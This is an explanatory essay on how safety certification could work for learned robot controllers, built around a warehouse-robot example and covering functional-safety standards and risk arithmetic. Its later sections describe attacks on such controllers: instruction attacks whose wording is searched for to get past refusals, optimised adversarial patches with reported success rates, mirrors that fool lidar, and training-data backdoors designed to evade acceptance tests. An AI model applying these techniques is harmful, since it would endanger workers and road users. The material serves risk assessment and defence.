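# What a certifiable safety property for a learned controller could be

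## What would a safety certificate for a learned controller say?

A learned controller is a system whose control commands come wholly or partly from a model trained on data. Examples include self-driving taxis and robot arms that learned to grasp objects from recorded examples. Such machines are still a minority. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them from an older generation that repeats a single task such as spray-painting cars. But the newer kind is spreading. General-purpose AI models can now run robots, and the paper cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

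A safety certificate is a written statement from an independent body that a product meets stated requirements. Engineers have had decades to agree on those requirements for cranes and circular saws, but not for learned controllers. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers on the subject and found no certification method for software built with machine learning. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment of July 2026 made it the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. Harmonised standards on AI under that regulation do not exist yet, so European certifiers will soon have to sign statements about learned components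 without an agreed machinery standard to cite.

### The control loop, and what training changes

The example from here on is a warehouse robot. It weighs 80 kg, carries cameras and a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light), takes instructions from staff in ordinary language, and moves among people at up to 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace.

Like most autonomous machines, the robot works in a loop. Its cameras and lidar produce images and distances. A learned policy, here a neural network, turns those readings into a command, say a speed and a steering angle. The motors carry out the command, the robot moves, and the sensors read the changed scene. If the loop runs twenty times a second, the robot at full speed covers 10 cm between decisions.

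In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rules that turn sensor readings into actions. For example, one line might set the speed to zero whenever the lidar reports an obstacle nearer than 1.5 m. A reviewer can find that line, compare it with the requirement, and test the robot with obstacles at 1.4 m and 1.6 m. A learned policy may well stop for people too, perhaps more reliably than the written rule would, but it has no line of code that a reviewer can check for this behavior. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a shift from deduction to induction, because a training process now derives from examples the rules that programmers used to write. Any specification therefore has to cover the data and the training as well as the code.

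The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly on inputs between the examples, and sometimes it doesn't. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The warehouse policy could similarly learn to slow down for high-visibility vests instead of people, and a test in a warehouse where everybody wears a vest would never expose the mistake.

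The certifier also cannot write down the missing requirement and check the network against it. "Stop for people" is clear in English, but the network operates on pixels, and nobody knows how to define the set of images that contain a person in those terms. The National Academies conclude that formal proof covers only narrow questions about such networks, and that verification has to rely on testing.

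### Hazard, risk and safety property

The word "safety" has two technical meanings, and a certificate can go wrong by sliding from one to the other.

The older meaning concerns harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards organisations for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The moving robot is a hazard. The risk depends on how often people cross its path, how often it fails to avoid them, whether they can get out of the way, and how badly a collision would injure them. Safety in this sense is freedom from intolerable risk, and the guide ties what is tolerable to "the current values of society". This is a social judgement that cannot be derived from measurements of the robot. The guide also counts damage to property and the environment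 as harm, whereas the European Union's regulation defines hazard and risk only in terms of injury or damage to health.

The other meaning comes from computer science and has nothing to do with probability. A safety property, informally, is a statement that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. Model one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of such runs. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

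σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any infinite continuation. In words: whenever a run violates the property, there is an identifiable point by which the violation has happened, and nothing that follows can undo it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that opening stretch a bad prefix.

Safety properties are attractive to a certifier because a finite log can refute them. "The robot never exceeds 2 m/s" is a safety property, and a log that ends with a true speed of 2.1 m/s refutes it for good. "The robot eventually delivers every parcel" is a liveness property, a promise that something good will happen, and no finite log can refute it because the parcel might still arrive. Adding a deadline produces a safety property, such as "the robot stops within one second of a stop command." A limit on a long-run rate, such as fewer than one collision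 per million hours, is not a safety property. A bad week makes the claim less believable but can't refute it, because later good behaviour could always bring the average back down.

Under the formal meaning, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as Hillel Wayne notes in the newsletter Computer Things. But doing nothing isn't always safe for a physical machine, since a robot parked across a fire exit is still a hazard. Satisfying a safety property therefore doesn't necessarily reduce risk.

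Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties use an invariance argument, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Each step of the robot's loop passes through the learned policy, so anyone who wants such a proof must either establish something about the policy's output for every input it could receive or add a component after the policy that preserves the condition whatever the policy commands.

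### The parts of a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines certification as attestation by a third party who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. An attestation is a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed. According to the standard, an attestation does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

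A certificate can be divided into a claim, the conditions the claim depends on, the evidence for it, and the body that attests it. In the EU, a designated assessor called a notified body issues type-examination certificates for machine designs, and these have all four parts in some form. The right-hand column below shows what each part might contain in an imagined certificate for the robot's speed limit.

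| Part | EU type-examination certificate | Certificate for the robot's speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The machine type complies with the applicable health and safety requirements | The robot never exceeds 2 m/s |
| Conditions | Type number, expiry date, any conditions attached | This drive unit, level floor, load within the rated maximum |
| Evidence | References to the standards or specifications applied | Track tests, analysis of the circuit that limits motor speed |
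| Body | Name and number of the notified body | Name of the laboratory that ran the tests |

The European claim is much vaguer than the other. Its meaning depends on the requirements it refers to, and some of those are open-ended. For instance, machinery with self-evolving behaviour must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", which means little until the manufacturer has defined the task and the space. A warehouse owner who buys the robot also sees the certification result but little of the evidence. The notified body records its tests in an evaluation report, which European Union rules let it release only with the manufacturer's agreement, although authorities can ask for the results.

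A certificate can also become out of date. The ISO/IEC vocabulary provides for surveillance, in which the assessor repeats some of the checks to keep the statement valid, and for suspending or withdrawing the statement when the product no longer meets the requirements.

### Five claims about one robot

Engineers and regulators have proposed quite different claims for a safety certificate. The five main candidates, applied to the warehouse robot with illustrative numbers, are as follows.

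- Refusal rate: the robot's model declines at least 99% of the harmful instructions in a named test set.
- Actuation bound: whatever the policy commands, the drive system never moves the robot faster than 2 m/s.
- Behavioural envelope: the robot never comes so close to a person, given its speed, that it could not stop before contact.
- Runtime monitor: whenever the policy issues a command that would break a stated rule, a separate component detects it and applies the brakes within a tenth of a second.
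- Operational design domain: the robot drives itself only in mapped aisles with dry floors and adequate light, and comes to a stop when any of those conditions fails.

A mathematical proof about the neural network could support one of the five claims, but it is not itself one of them. Such a proof might establish that the policy commands a speed below 0.5 m/s for every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a stated amount. The proof covers only the function from images to speed commands. By itself, it does not establish how the robot will behave near a worker in the aisle, because the robot's camera may be dirty and its brakes may be worn.

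### The tests each claim will face

The claim in a certificate should first be precise enough that two competent people with a complete record of what the robot did would agree on whether it held. "The robot is safe" fails this test. Suppose the robot, moving at 0.3 m/s, clips the heel of a worker who steps backwards into its path, and leaves a bruise. Anyone who takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, as the ISO/IEC guide observes the public often does, will call the claim false. Under the guide's own definition, one bruise doesn't settle the question, which depends on whether society tolerates bruises at the rate this robot causes them. An engineer who equates safety with the speed limit will find no violation. Specialists disagree too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, records that no concise definition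 exists, and sorts the participants' versions into safety with respect to the system's states, to adversaries, and to the people around it. The ISO/IEC guide recommends naming the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". Under that rule, the certificate would describe the robot as "limited to 2 m/s", which can be checked against the record.

A precise claim may still be one that only the manufacturer can confirm, so the next test is whether a competent outsider who has the robot and its documents can check it. Every method of checking has a gap. The workshop's participants noted that testing gives no formal guarantee, that proof does not scale to large networks, and that a monitor in operation often lacks the correct answers it would need for comparison. The National Academies sensibly recommend that a separate team collect its own test data, but they concede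 that some assumptions behind the results cannot be checked before deployment, including that the training data covers the ways in which future surprises will differ from past experience. How much this matters depends on the claim. An outsider with a radar gun can make real progress on checking a speed limit, but a claim about how the robot treats people it has never seen before is much harder to check.

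Satisfying the claim may not reduce harm. An 80 kg robot can comply with its speed limit and still run into everybody at 1.9 m/s. We can use the elements of risk to check how each target would reduce harm. A lower speed makes collisions less severe and gives people more time to get out of the way. Keeping the robot to certain aisles reduces exposure. An envelope or a monitor, if it works, prevents some collisions. Refusing bad instructions helps only with harm that begins with an instruction, and the worker with the bruised heel had not given one. Percentages need particular care because they don't show whether the mistakes are a nuisance or a catastrophe. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

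Unlike a circular saw, a learned controller may need retraining after it is certified, and the certifier's evidence may then apply to a network that is no longer running. A warehouse is what the National Academies call an open world, where new vehicles, packaging and clothing turn up even within the intended conditions of use, so the operator has to collect data on them and retrain the policy. European law requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity and to get additional approval for it. A certificate can last five years, so a manufacturer that retrains monthly could produce sixty versions of the policy before it expires. If a circuit outside the policy enforces the speed limit, the evidence for that limit carries over between versions, but a refusal rate has to be measured again on each new network.

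The last test assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses inputs to defeat it, whether with a sticker on a rack, a carefully worded instruction or altered software. Researchers have fooled real vision systems with stickers, and the National Academies reported in 2025 that on RobustBench, a well-established public benchmark, developers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70%. A low measured error rate gives less assurance when there is an attacker. If the policy misreads one image in a million, an ordinary work shift may pass without trouble, but an attacker who finds that image can print it and tape it to a rack, where the robot will encounter it on every pass.

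## Do existing safety standards cover deliberate attack?

Existing safety standards mostly don't cover deliberate attack. They deal with machines that break, machines that work as designed but not well enough, and people who use machines carelessly. Separate cybersecurity standards cover attacks. That division was tolerable when attacking a car meant breaking into one of its computers, but it fits badly when a sticker can mislead the controller without any break-in.

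### From a hazard to an integrity level

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and many sector standards build on it, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Engineers list the ways the machine could hurt somebody, estimate the risk of each, and decide how much of that risk they have to remove. IEC 61508 recognises an order of preference for reducing risk, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469. The designer should first make the machine inherently safer, then add guards and protective devices, which is the step functional safety belongs to, and only then rely on information for users.

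On the warehouse robot, a lighter body would be inherently safer design. A laser scanner that cuts power to the motors when something enters a zone ahead is a protective device. "Stop when a person enters the zone" is a safety function, which brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its integrity level. IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each with a target range for dangerous failures.

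| Level | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The scanner in a busy warehouse acts many times a day, so the middle column applies. At SIL 2 it may fail dangerously no more than about once in a million hours. For random hardware failures, the manufacturer has to provide evidence calculated from component failure rates. Nobody can calculate a rate for design mistakes, so the standard requires development and review methods that become stricter at higher levels. Neither kind of evidence helps much when a network mistakes a person for a shadow even though its hardware and code are working correctly.

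ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, and derives them from three ratings of each hazardous event:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (situations that fill more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than nine drivers in ten could avoid the harm).

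If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level as the standard's table. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that swerves by itself at motorway speed is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. A bump while parking might be rated S1, E4 and C2, which gives A. Engineers can sometimes meet a high level by splitting it between independent components, which matters for runtime monitors.

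### Systems that fail without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. But a system that has to interpret its surroundings can be dangerous without any such departure. For example, every part of an emergency braking system may meet its specification while the system as a whole cannot recognise a trailer against low sun. ISO (2022) covers such cases in a separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, or SOTIF). It addresses risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. Its introduction singles out machine learning as a source of these.

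An insufficiency may have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the weak perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. For the robot that learned to slow down for high-visibility vests instead of people, the triggering condition could be a visitor in a dark coat.

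Developers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, which gives four areas. The dark coat scenario is at first unknown and hazardous. Once a test reveals the problem, the scenario is known and hazardous. The developer can then retrain the network or restrict the conditions in which the robot operates, and test again. If the fix works, the scenario becomes known and safe. The fourth area, unknown and safe, needs no action. Nobody can list the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, so developers search for them with long test runs, simulation and monitoring in the field, and then argue that the ones they haven't found are rare enough.

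### How rare is rare enough?

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, set out the arithmetic behind that argument:

A_H = P_S|C · P_C|E · P_E|HB · R_HB

A_H is the acceptance criterion, the rate of severe harm that the developer must not exceed. R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. P_E|HB is the conditional probability that hazardous behaviour leads to a critical event, P_C|E that nobody can control the event, and P_S|C that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

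Suppose the hazardous behaviour is that the warehouse robot takes a blind corner at full speed because its network has read the corner as open aisle. The numbers here are invented. Somebody is standing round the corner one time in ten, so P_E|HB = 0.1. One person in five cannot get out of the way, so P_C|E = 0.2. One collision in twenty causes a serious injury, so P_S|C = 0.05. The three multiply to 0.001. If the warehouse accepts one serious injury per ten million robot-hours, A_H is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the formula allows

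R_HB = 10⁻⁷ / 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one corner taken too fast in every 10,000 hours. That is a figure a test can address. About 30,000 hours without a single such failure would support it with 95% confidence, and twenty robots running day and night would get there in about two months. The formula also shows where else the developer could make improvements. If a softer bumper halves the chance of serious injury, the corner error may occur twice as often for the same risk.

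Testing is harder for cars. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that demonstrating the usual acceptance rates for automated driving would take hundreds of millions of miles of testing. But even the easy warehouse calculation assumes that the test hours resemble later hours of operation, which is easy to overlook.

### What the newer documents add for AI

Two documents from 2024 extend this approach to learned components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in vehicles. It adds a model of how errors arise in a trained system, a life cycle that includes retraining and renewed approval, and guidance on specifying and checking datasets. The manufacturer has to build an assurance argument for its own project and support it with evidence. The document sets no detailed product requirements, on the grounds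 that applications of AI vary too much and the technology is changing too fast. The older standards still cover hazard analysis. ISO's catalogue already lists the document for revision.

TR 5469 applies to any industry. The report notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. Its main contribution is a grid of usage levels and technology classes. Usage levels run from A1, where AI can make decisions inside a safety-related system, down to D, where the AI is so well separated that it cannot affect any safety function. Existing standards suffice for Class I technology, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Classes II and III.

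The same robot can fall into quite different cells of this grid. If a conventional laser scanner does the emergency braking, the learned policy is probably at level C, because it performs no safety function but an unsafe policy would make the scanner intervene more often. If the network itself triggers braking for people, it moves to level A1, where TR 5469 offers no route to sufficient risk reduction for a Class III network. A manufacturer can therefore make certification considerably easier by changing which functions depend on the network, without changing the network itself.

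Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, doubts that TR 5469 fits controllers at all. The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge, plus an algorithm that consults the model and produces, for instance, a prediction. The algorithm is supposed to be ordinary software with no safety role of its own. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) compares this description with adaptive flight control, in which NASA used neural networks to keep a modified F-15 flyable after the loss of control surfaces. In that case the learned part is the controller, so it issues commands to the actuators, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that standards had not adequately addressed the functional safety of adaptive controllers and that TR 5469 does not change this.

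The objection rests partly on "prediction", which the report gives only as an example of an output, so a generous reading of the description could include a steering command. The description of the algorithm as something like a software library is harder to defend. The grid also supports Ladkin's conclusion, for a separate reason. A footnote restricts levels A1 to C to systems that learn only during development, so a controller that keeps learning in operation fits only at level D, where by definition it cannot affect a safety function.

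TR 5469 is also purely informative, so nobody can strictly comply with it. A successor with requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. BSI, the British standards body, says Part 3 will include "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which doesn't suggest a test that a product could fail.

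### Who owns an altered road sign?

Suppose somebody sticks tape on a speed limit sign so that a passing car reads it as a stop sign and brakes hard in fast traffic. This person has not touched the car, its software or any network it connects to.

Parts of ISO 21448 seem to cover the tape on the sign, and other parts seem to exclude it. A table in the introduction assigns causes of hazardous events to standards, and it gives ISO 21448 both the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", and functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms. If the tape had blown off a lorry and landed on the sign, the standard would clearly apply. However, its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. Its definition of misuse also leaves out any use of the system with the intention to cause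 harm. These last two exclusions fit awkwardly, because the person with the tape isn't really using the system, but they make it fairly clear that the committee didn't want SOTIF engineers to be responsible for malice. A 2019 forerunner, published in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), said outright that it did not address security, though it acknowledged that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour that somebody needs to address.

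The table assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Manufacturers commonly use that standard to meet UN Regulation 155, which requires a cybersecurity management system for approval of new vehicle types in countries that apply it. The standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the electrical and electronic systems of vehicles, including their components and interfaces. That scope includes the camera and the network that processes its images, but not a road sign. Whether the standard covers an attack that puts tape on a sign therefore depends on whether the network's tendency to misread the tape counts as a security vulnerability of the vehicle.

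Most people who write about the problem from the security side assume that it does. A presentation from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform, *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), lists this exact sign among the threats. A report on autonomous driving by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives fooling a traffic sign recognition system as an example of an attack. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), written at the European Commission's research centre, treats patches on signs as a matter for cybersecurity risk assessment.

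Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, argue that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully covers the failures of neural networks, and they apply both to the same weaknesses. In the safety analysis, they give crafted inputs that cause a misclassification the worst controllability rating, C3, because a highly automated car has no driver to step in. In the security analysis, they rate impact and feasibility instead. For a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see empty road, they rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker needs to get physically close, and the overall risk as high.

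The most natural reading of the standards is that SOTIF (ISO 21448) covers the network's weakness and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the attacker. A network that misreads taped signs has a functional insufficiency however the tape got there, but only the security analysis covers who might put it there on purpose. This division can work if the safety and security teams talk to each other, but it also lets each team finish its analysis by referring the problem to the other. A certificate that cites only ISO 21448 contains no claim about deliberate attack.

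The gap is wider outside the car industry. The vehicle standards don't apply to a warehouse robot, but TR 5469 does, and it separates two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs corrupt the running software, as when an oversized message overflows a memory buffer, and ordinary IT security standards deal with those. Others leave the software intact but make the model compute a wrong answer. TR 5469 mentions physical stickers as an example and says that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient for this second kind. It recommends supervision functions that take over when they detect a problem, and describes several defences, some of which later attacks defeated. But a note limits the report to keeping the system functionally safe under attack and excludes controlling the malicious action itself.

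### What an opponent does to the numbers

The safety standards cannot simply add attacks as one more cause of failure with its own probability, because the probabilities they use apply only when nobody is choosing the inputs.

An attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong, such as the misread image taped to a rack, even if that input would rarely occur in ordinary operation. The SOTIF argument that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare therefore gives little assurance against deliberate attack.

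The robot at the blind corner shows how far the numbers can move. Testing supported a rate of one error in 10,000 hours. Now somebody tapes up a printed pattern that makes this corner look like open aisle. If the robot passes ten times an hour and the pattern works every time, R_HB rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10 per hour. The attacker also picks the corner, and picks the one next to the packing station, where somebody is in the way half the time, so P_E|HB goes from 0.1 to 0.5. With the other two factors unchanged,

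0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 per hour,

which is one serious injury every twenty hours, or 500,000 times the accepted rate. The test data were not wrong. They described how often such a pattern turns up when nobody puts it there.

The exposure rating in ISO 26262 has the same weakness. Suppose a car's misreading of a sign could kill and the driver could not prevent it, which makes it S3 and C3. If an everyday situation causes the misreading, exposure is E4 and the result is ASIL D. If only an unusual arrangement of tape causes it, exposure might be E1, and the result drops to ASIL A. The engineering requirements are then less strict because the arrangement is rare in ordinary traffic, even though someone could reproduce it deliberately.

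Deliberate attack also weakens redundancy. If two cameras with separate networks each miss one person in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But an attacker looks for an input that defeats both. According to TR 5469, adversarial examples generally carry over well from one model architecture to another, and combining diverse models doesn't always harden a system against them. Copies of the controller also share its weaknesses, so the same printed pattern may work on every robot of that type, in every warehouse, at the same time.

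Applying the formula to attacks would require estimating how often they happen. Hamon and Junklewitz explain that security analysts seldom manage this because they lack meaningful measures and enough test data, and that machine learning makes both problems worse. Analysts instead study whether an attack is feasible, which for Hamon and Junklewitz means whether someone could reproduce it from the published description or code and whether it works under real conditions. This is a sensible substitute, but it measures how difficult an attack is now, not how often attacks happen. A feasibility rating can rise from medium to high when someone posts a ready-to-print file for the attack, even if the vehicle hasn't changed.

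Some terms in the formula remain more reliable under attack than others. The chance that a collision causes serious injury depends largely on the robot's mass, shape and speed. An attacker who can only alter what the cameras see cannot change the robot's mass. They may be able to increase its speed, but only up to whatever limit the drive system enforces independently of the network.

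## What can an attacker change?

An attacker's options depend on which part of a robot's control loop they can reach. A temporary worker who can talk to the warehouse robot has different options from a visitor who can tape a picture to a rack, and an engineer with access to the training data has more options than either. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 studies of attacks on robots run by large general-purpose models and sorts them by which of twelve boundaries the attacker crossed first. Most of these boundaries fit into four groups.

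| What the attacker controls | Access it takes | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A way to speak or type to the robot as a user | The task the robot sets out to do |
| Physical surroundings | A few minutes on the premises | What the robot makes of the scene |
| Sensor signals | Equipment within range of the sensor | The measurements, before the policy receives them |
| Software and training data | A login, a network connection or a place in the supply chain | The policy itself, or any other program in the loop |

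Instructions are the easiest target to reach, since every member of staff can give them. For an instruction to cause physical harm, the model must agree to it, the robot must form a plan that serves the harmful goal, and its body must be able to carry the plan out. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that many attacks that succeed as text fail at this last stage, because the object is out of reach or a collision limit stops the robot. Counting the requests that a model fails to refuse therefore overstates the physical risk from instructions, even though researchers have automated the search for wordings that get past a refusal. The count also leaves out the attacks in the other three rows of the table.

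*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, points out that an attacker who controls the surroundings needs no digital access. They might put up a notice that the robot reads correctly but wrongly treats as an order, or a pattern that makes the network misread the scene. Liu, Guo and colleagues class the pattern with attacks on sensors, because the image is the first thing to go wrong, but for a site manager both attacks depend on who can walk in and stick something on a wall. Mirrors are even harder to classify. The experiments in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors, with no electronics, to make obstacles appear or disappear for a lidar. A polished steel panel might conceivably do the same by accident.

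Access to software or training data is the hardest to get and the hardest to detect afterwards. Someone who tampers with the training examples can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. Attackers design backdoors to keep the robot's performance normal on ordinary tasks, so a certifier's acceptance test may well miss them.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Some can only watch how the robot behaves, while others have the network's internal parameters. A manufacturer should be wary of relying on the parameters staying secret, because anyone can buy a popular robot and take it apart.

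Half of the 58 studies deal with perception, and only two deal with the robot's memory and stored context. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that such counts measure research attention, not danger. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies on robot safety more widely and found that most concern physical safety and fewer concern cybersecurity.

### Bad luck and the worst case

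A robot that misses an obstacle because of a planted pattern may hit a person just as hard as one that misses it because of glare. But as the blind-corner example showed, a failure rate measured in ordinary operation includes only the failures caused by glare.

Let x stand for everything about one trip down an aisle, such as the light, the people and whatever hangs on the racks. Let p(x) be the probability of x in ordinary operation, and f(x) the chance that the robot fails when x occurs. A long test campaign estimates the average failure rate,

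Σ p(x) · f(x).

An attacker who can bring about any condition in some set A can instead impose

max f(x), over all x in A.

The set A depends on access: for the temporary worker it contains sentences, and for the visitor it contains pictures.

Experiments on robot policies show how far apart the two numbers can be. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each policy attempted 400 simulated handling tasks with nothing added to the scene, 400 with a random pattern on a 25 cm square, and 400 with a pattern optimised to disrupt the policy. There were two optimised patterns, and the last column gives the result for the more damaging one.

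| Policy | Tasks completed, no pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% |

The random pattern is a fair model of bad luck, such as an unfamiliar poster, and it lowers performance by 7 to 33 percentage points. The optimised pattern lowers it by 47 to 69. A tester who tried only random patterns would have missed most of that damage. The researchers computed their patterns on FastWAM alone and used no information from inside the other four policies, so keeping a policy's parameters secret gave it little protection.

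The patterns' position also mattered. When the researchers moved the same patterns to places unrelated to the object the robot had to handle, completion rates rose back to between 50% and 91%. In tasks with two objects, the researchers could choose which one the robot would mishandle. When they aimed one of the patterns at the second object, the policies completed only 10 of 300 attempts, but they handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failures.

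*VLAGuard* (2026) contains a similar comparison for an older policy, OpenVLA. OpenVLA failed 23% of simulated tasks with no pattern, 50% with a random pattern, and 100% with an optimised one.

Even these figures are only lower bounds on the worst case. A failed attack may mean that the robot is robust or that the researchers didn't find the right pattern. Distinguishing the two would require a mathematical guarantee over the whole set A.

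Some damaging conditions need no optimisation. One test in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) added a second robot arm to the scene. OpenVLA then completed at most 7% of its tasks, and π0 between 25% and 61%, depending on the type of task. The paper counts this as an attack, but two identical robots at neighbouring benches might produce much the same view in normal use. *Eva-VLA* (2025) also reports failures under ordinary physical variation, in simulation and on real robots.

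Fixing one weakness can also hide another. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a spotlight disrupted a policy in simulation. Training on more varied lighting seemed to solve the problem, but real-world tests showed that the retrained policy had stopped using colour. A certificate based on the simulated spotlight test would have recorded an improvement, even though the robot could no longer tell a red box from a green one.

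These numbers are a limited measure of safety for two reasons. They count failed tasks, so an arm that freezes scores the same as one that swings into somebody. They also come almost entirely from simulation. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that printed copies of their patterns also disrupted a real robot, but a printed pattern has to keep working as the viewing angle, lighting and camera exposure change. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues describes real-world validation as weaker than digital validation.

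### Do the attacks work on commercial products?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign recognition in a commercial car. For several years, the evidence on products on the market consisted of a few such demonstrations, each on a single vehicle.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from best-selling US brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, for the NDSS 2025 security conference). They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition system, building each against two research networks. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, using stop signs and 25 mph signs, with three drives for each combination. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations.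 In the other two, both on the same car, it hid the stop sign on all three drives. The success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The success rates in the original papers were also poor predictors of which attacks would work on the cars. One attack with a published success rate of 89.8% on unfamiliar networks had no effect on any of the cars, while another with a rate of 18.9% succeeded against one car every time. A certifier who relies on results from research models may therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack.

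Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars, having seen a sign for as little as one second, still remembered it a minute after the researchers had taken it away, and forgot it only once they had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the car takes ten independent looks at a sign. An attack that hides it 90% of the time succeeds overall with probability

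0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

while a fake sign that fools the network on only 10% of looks gets through with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5% on the networks the attacks were built to fool.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. Wang and colleagues say the causes remain partly unknown because the manufacturers' systems are closed.

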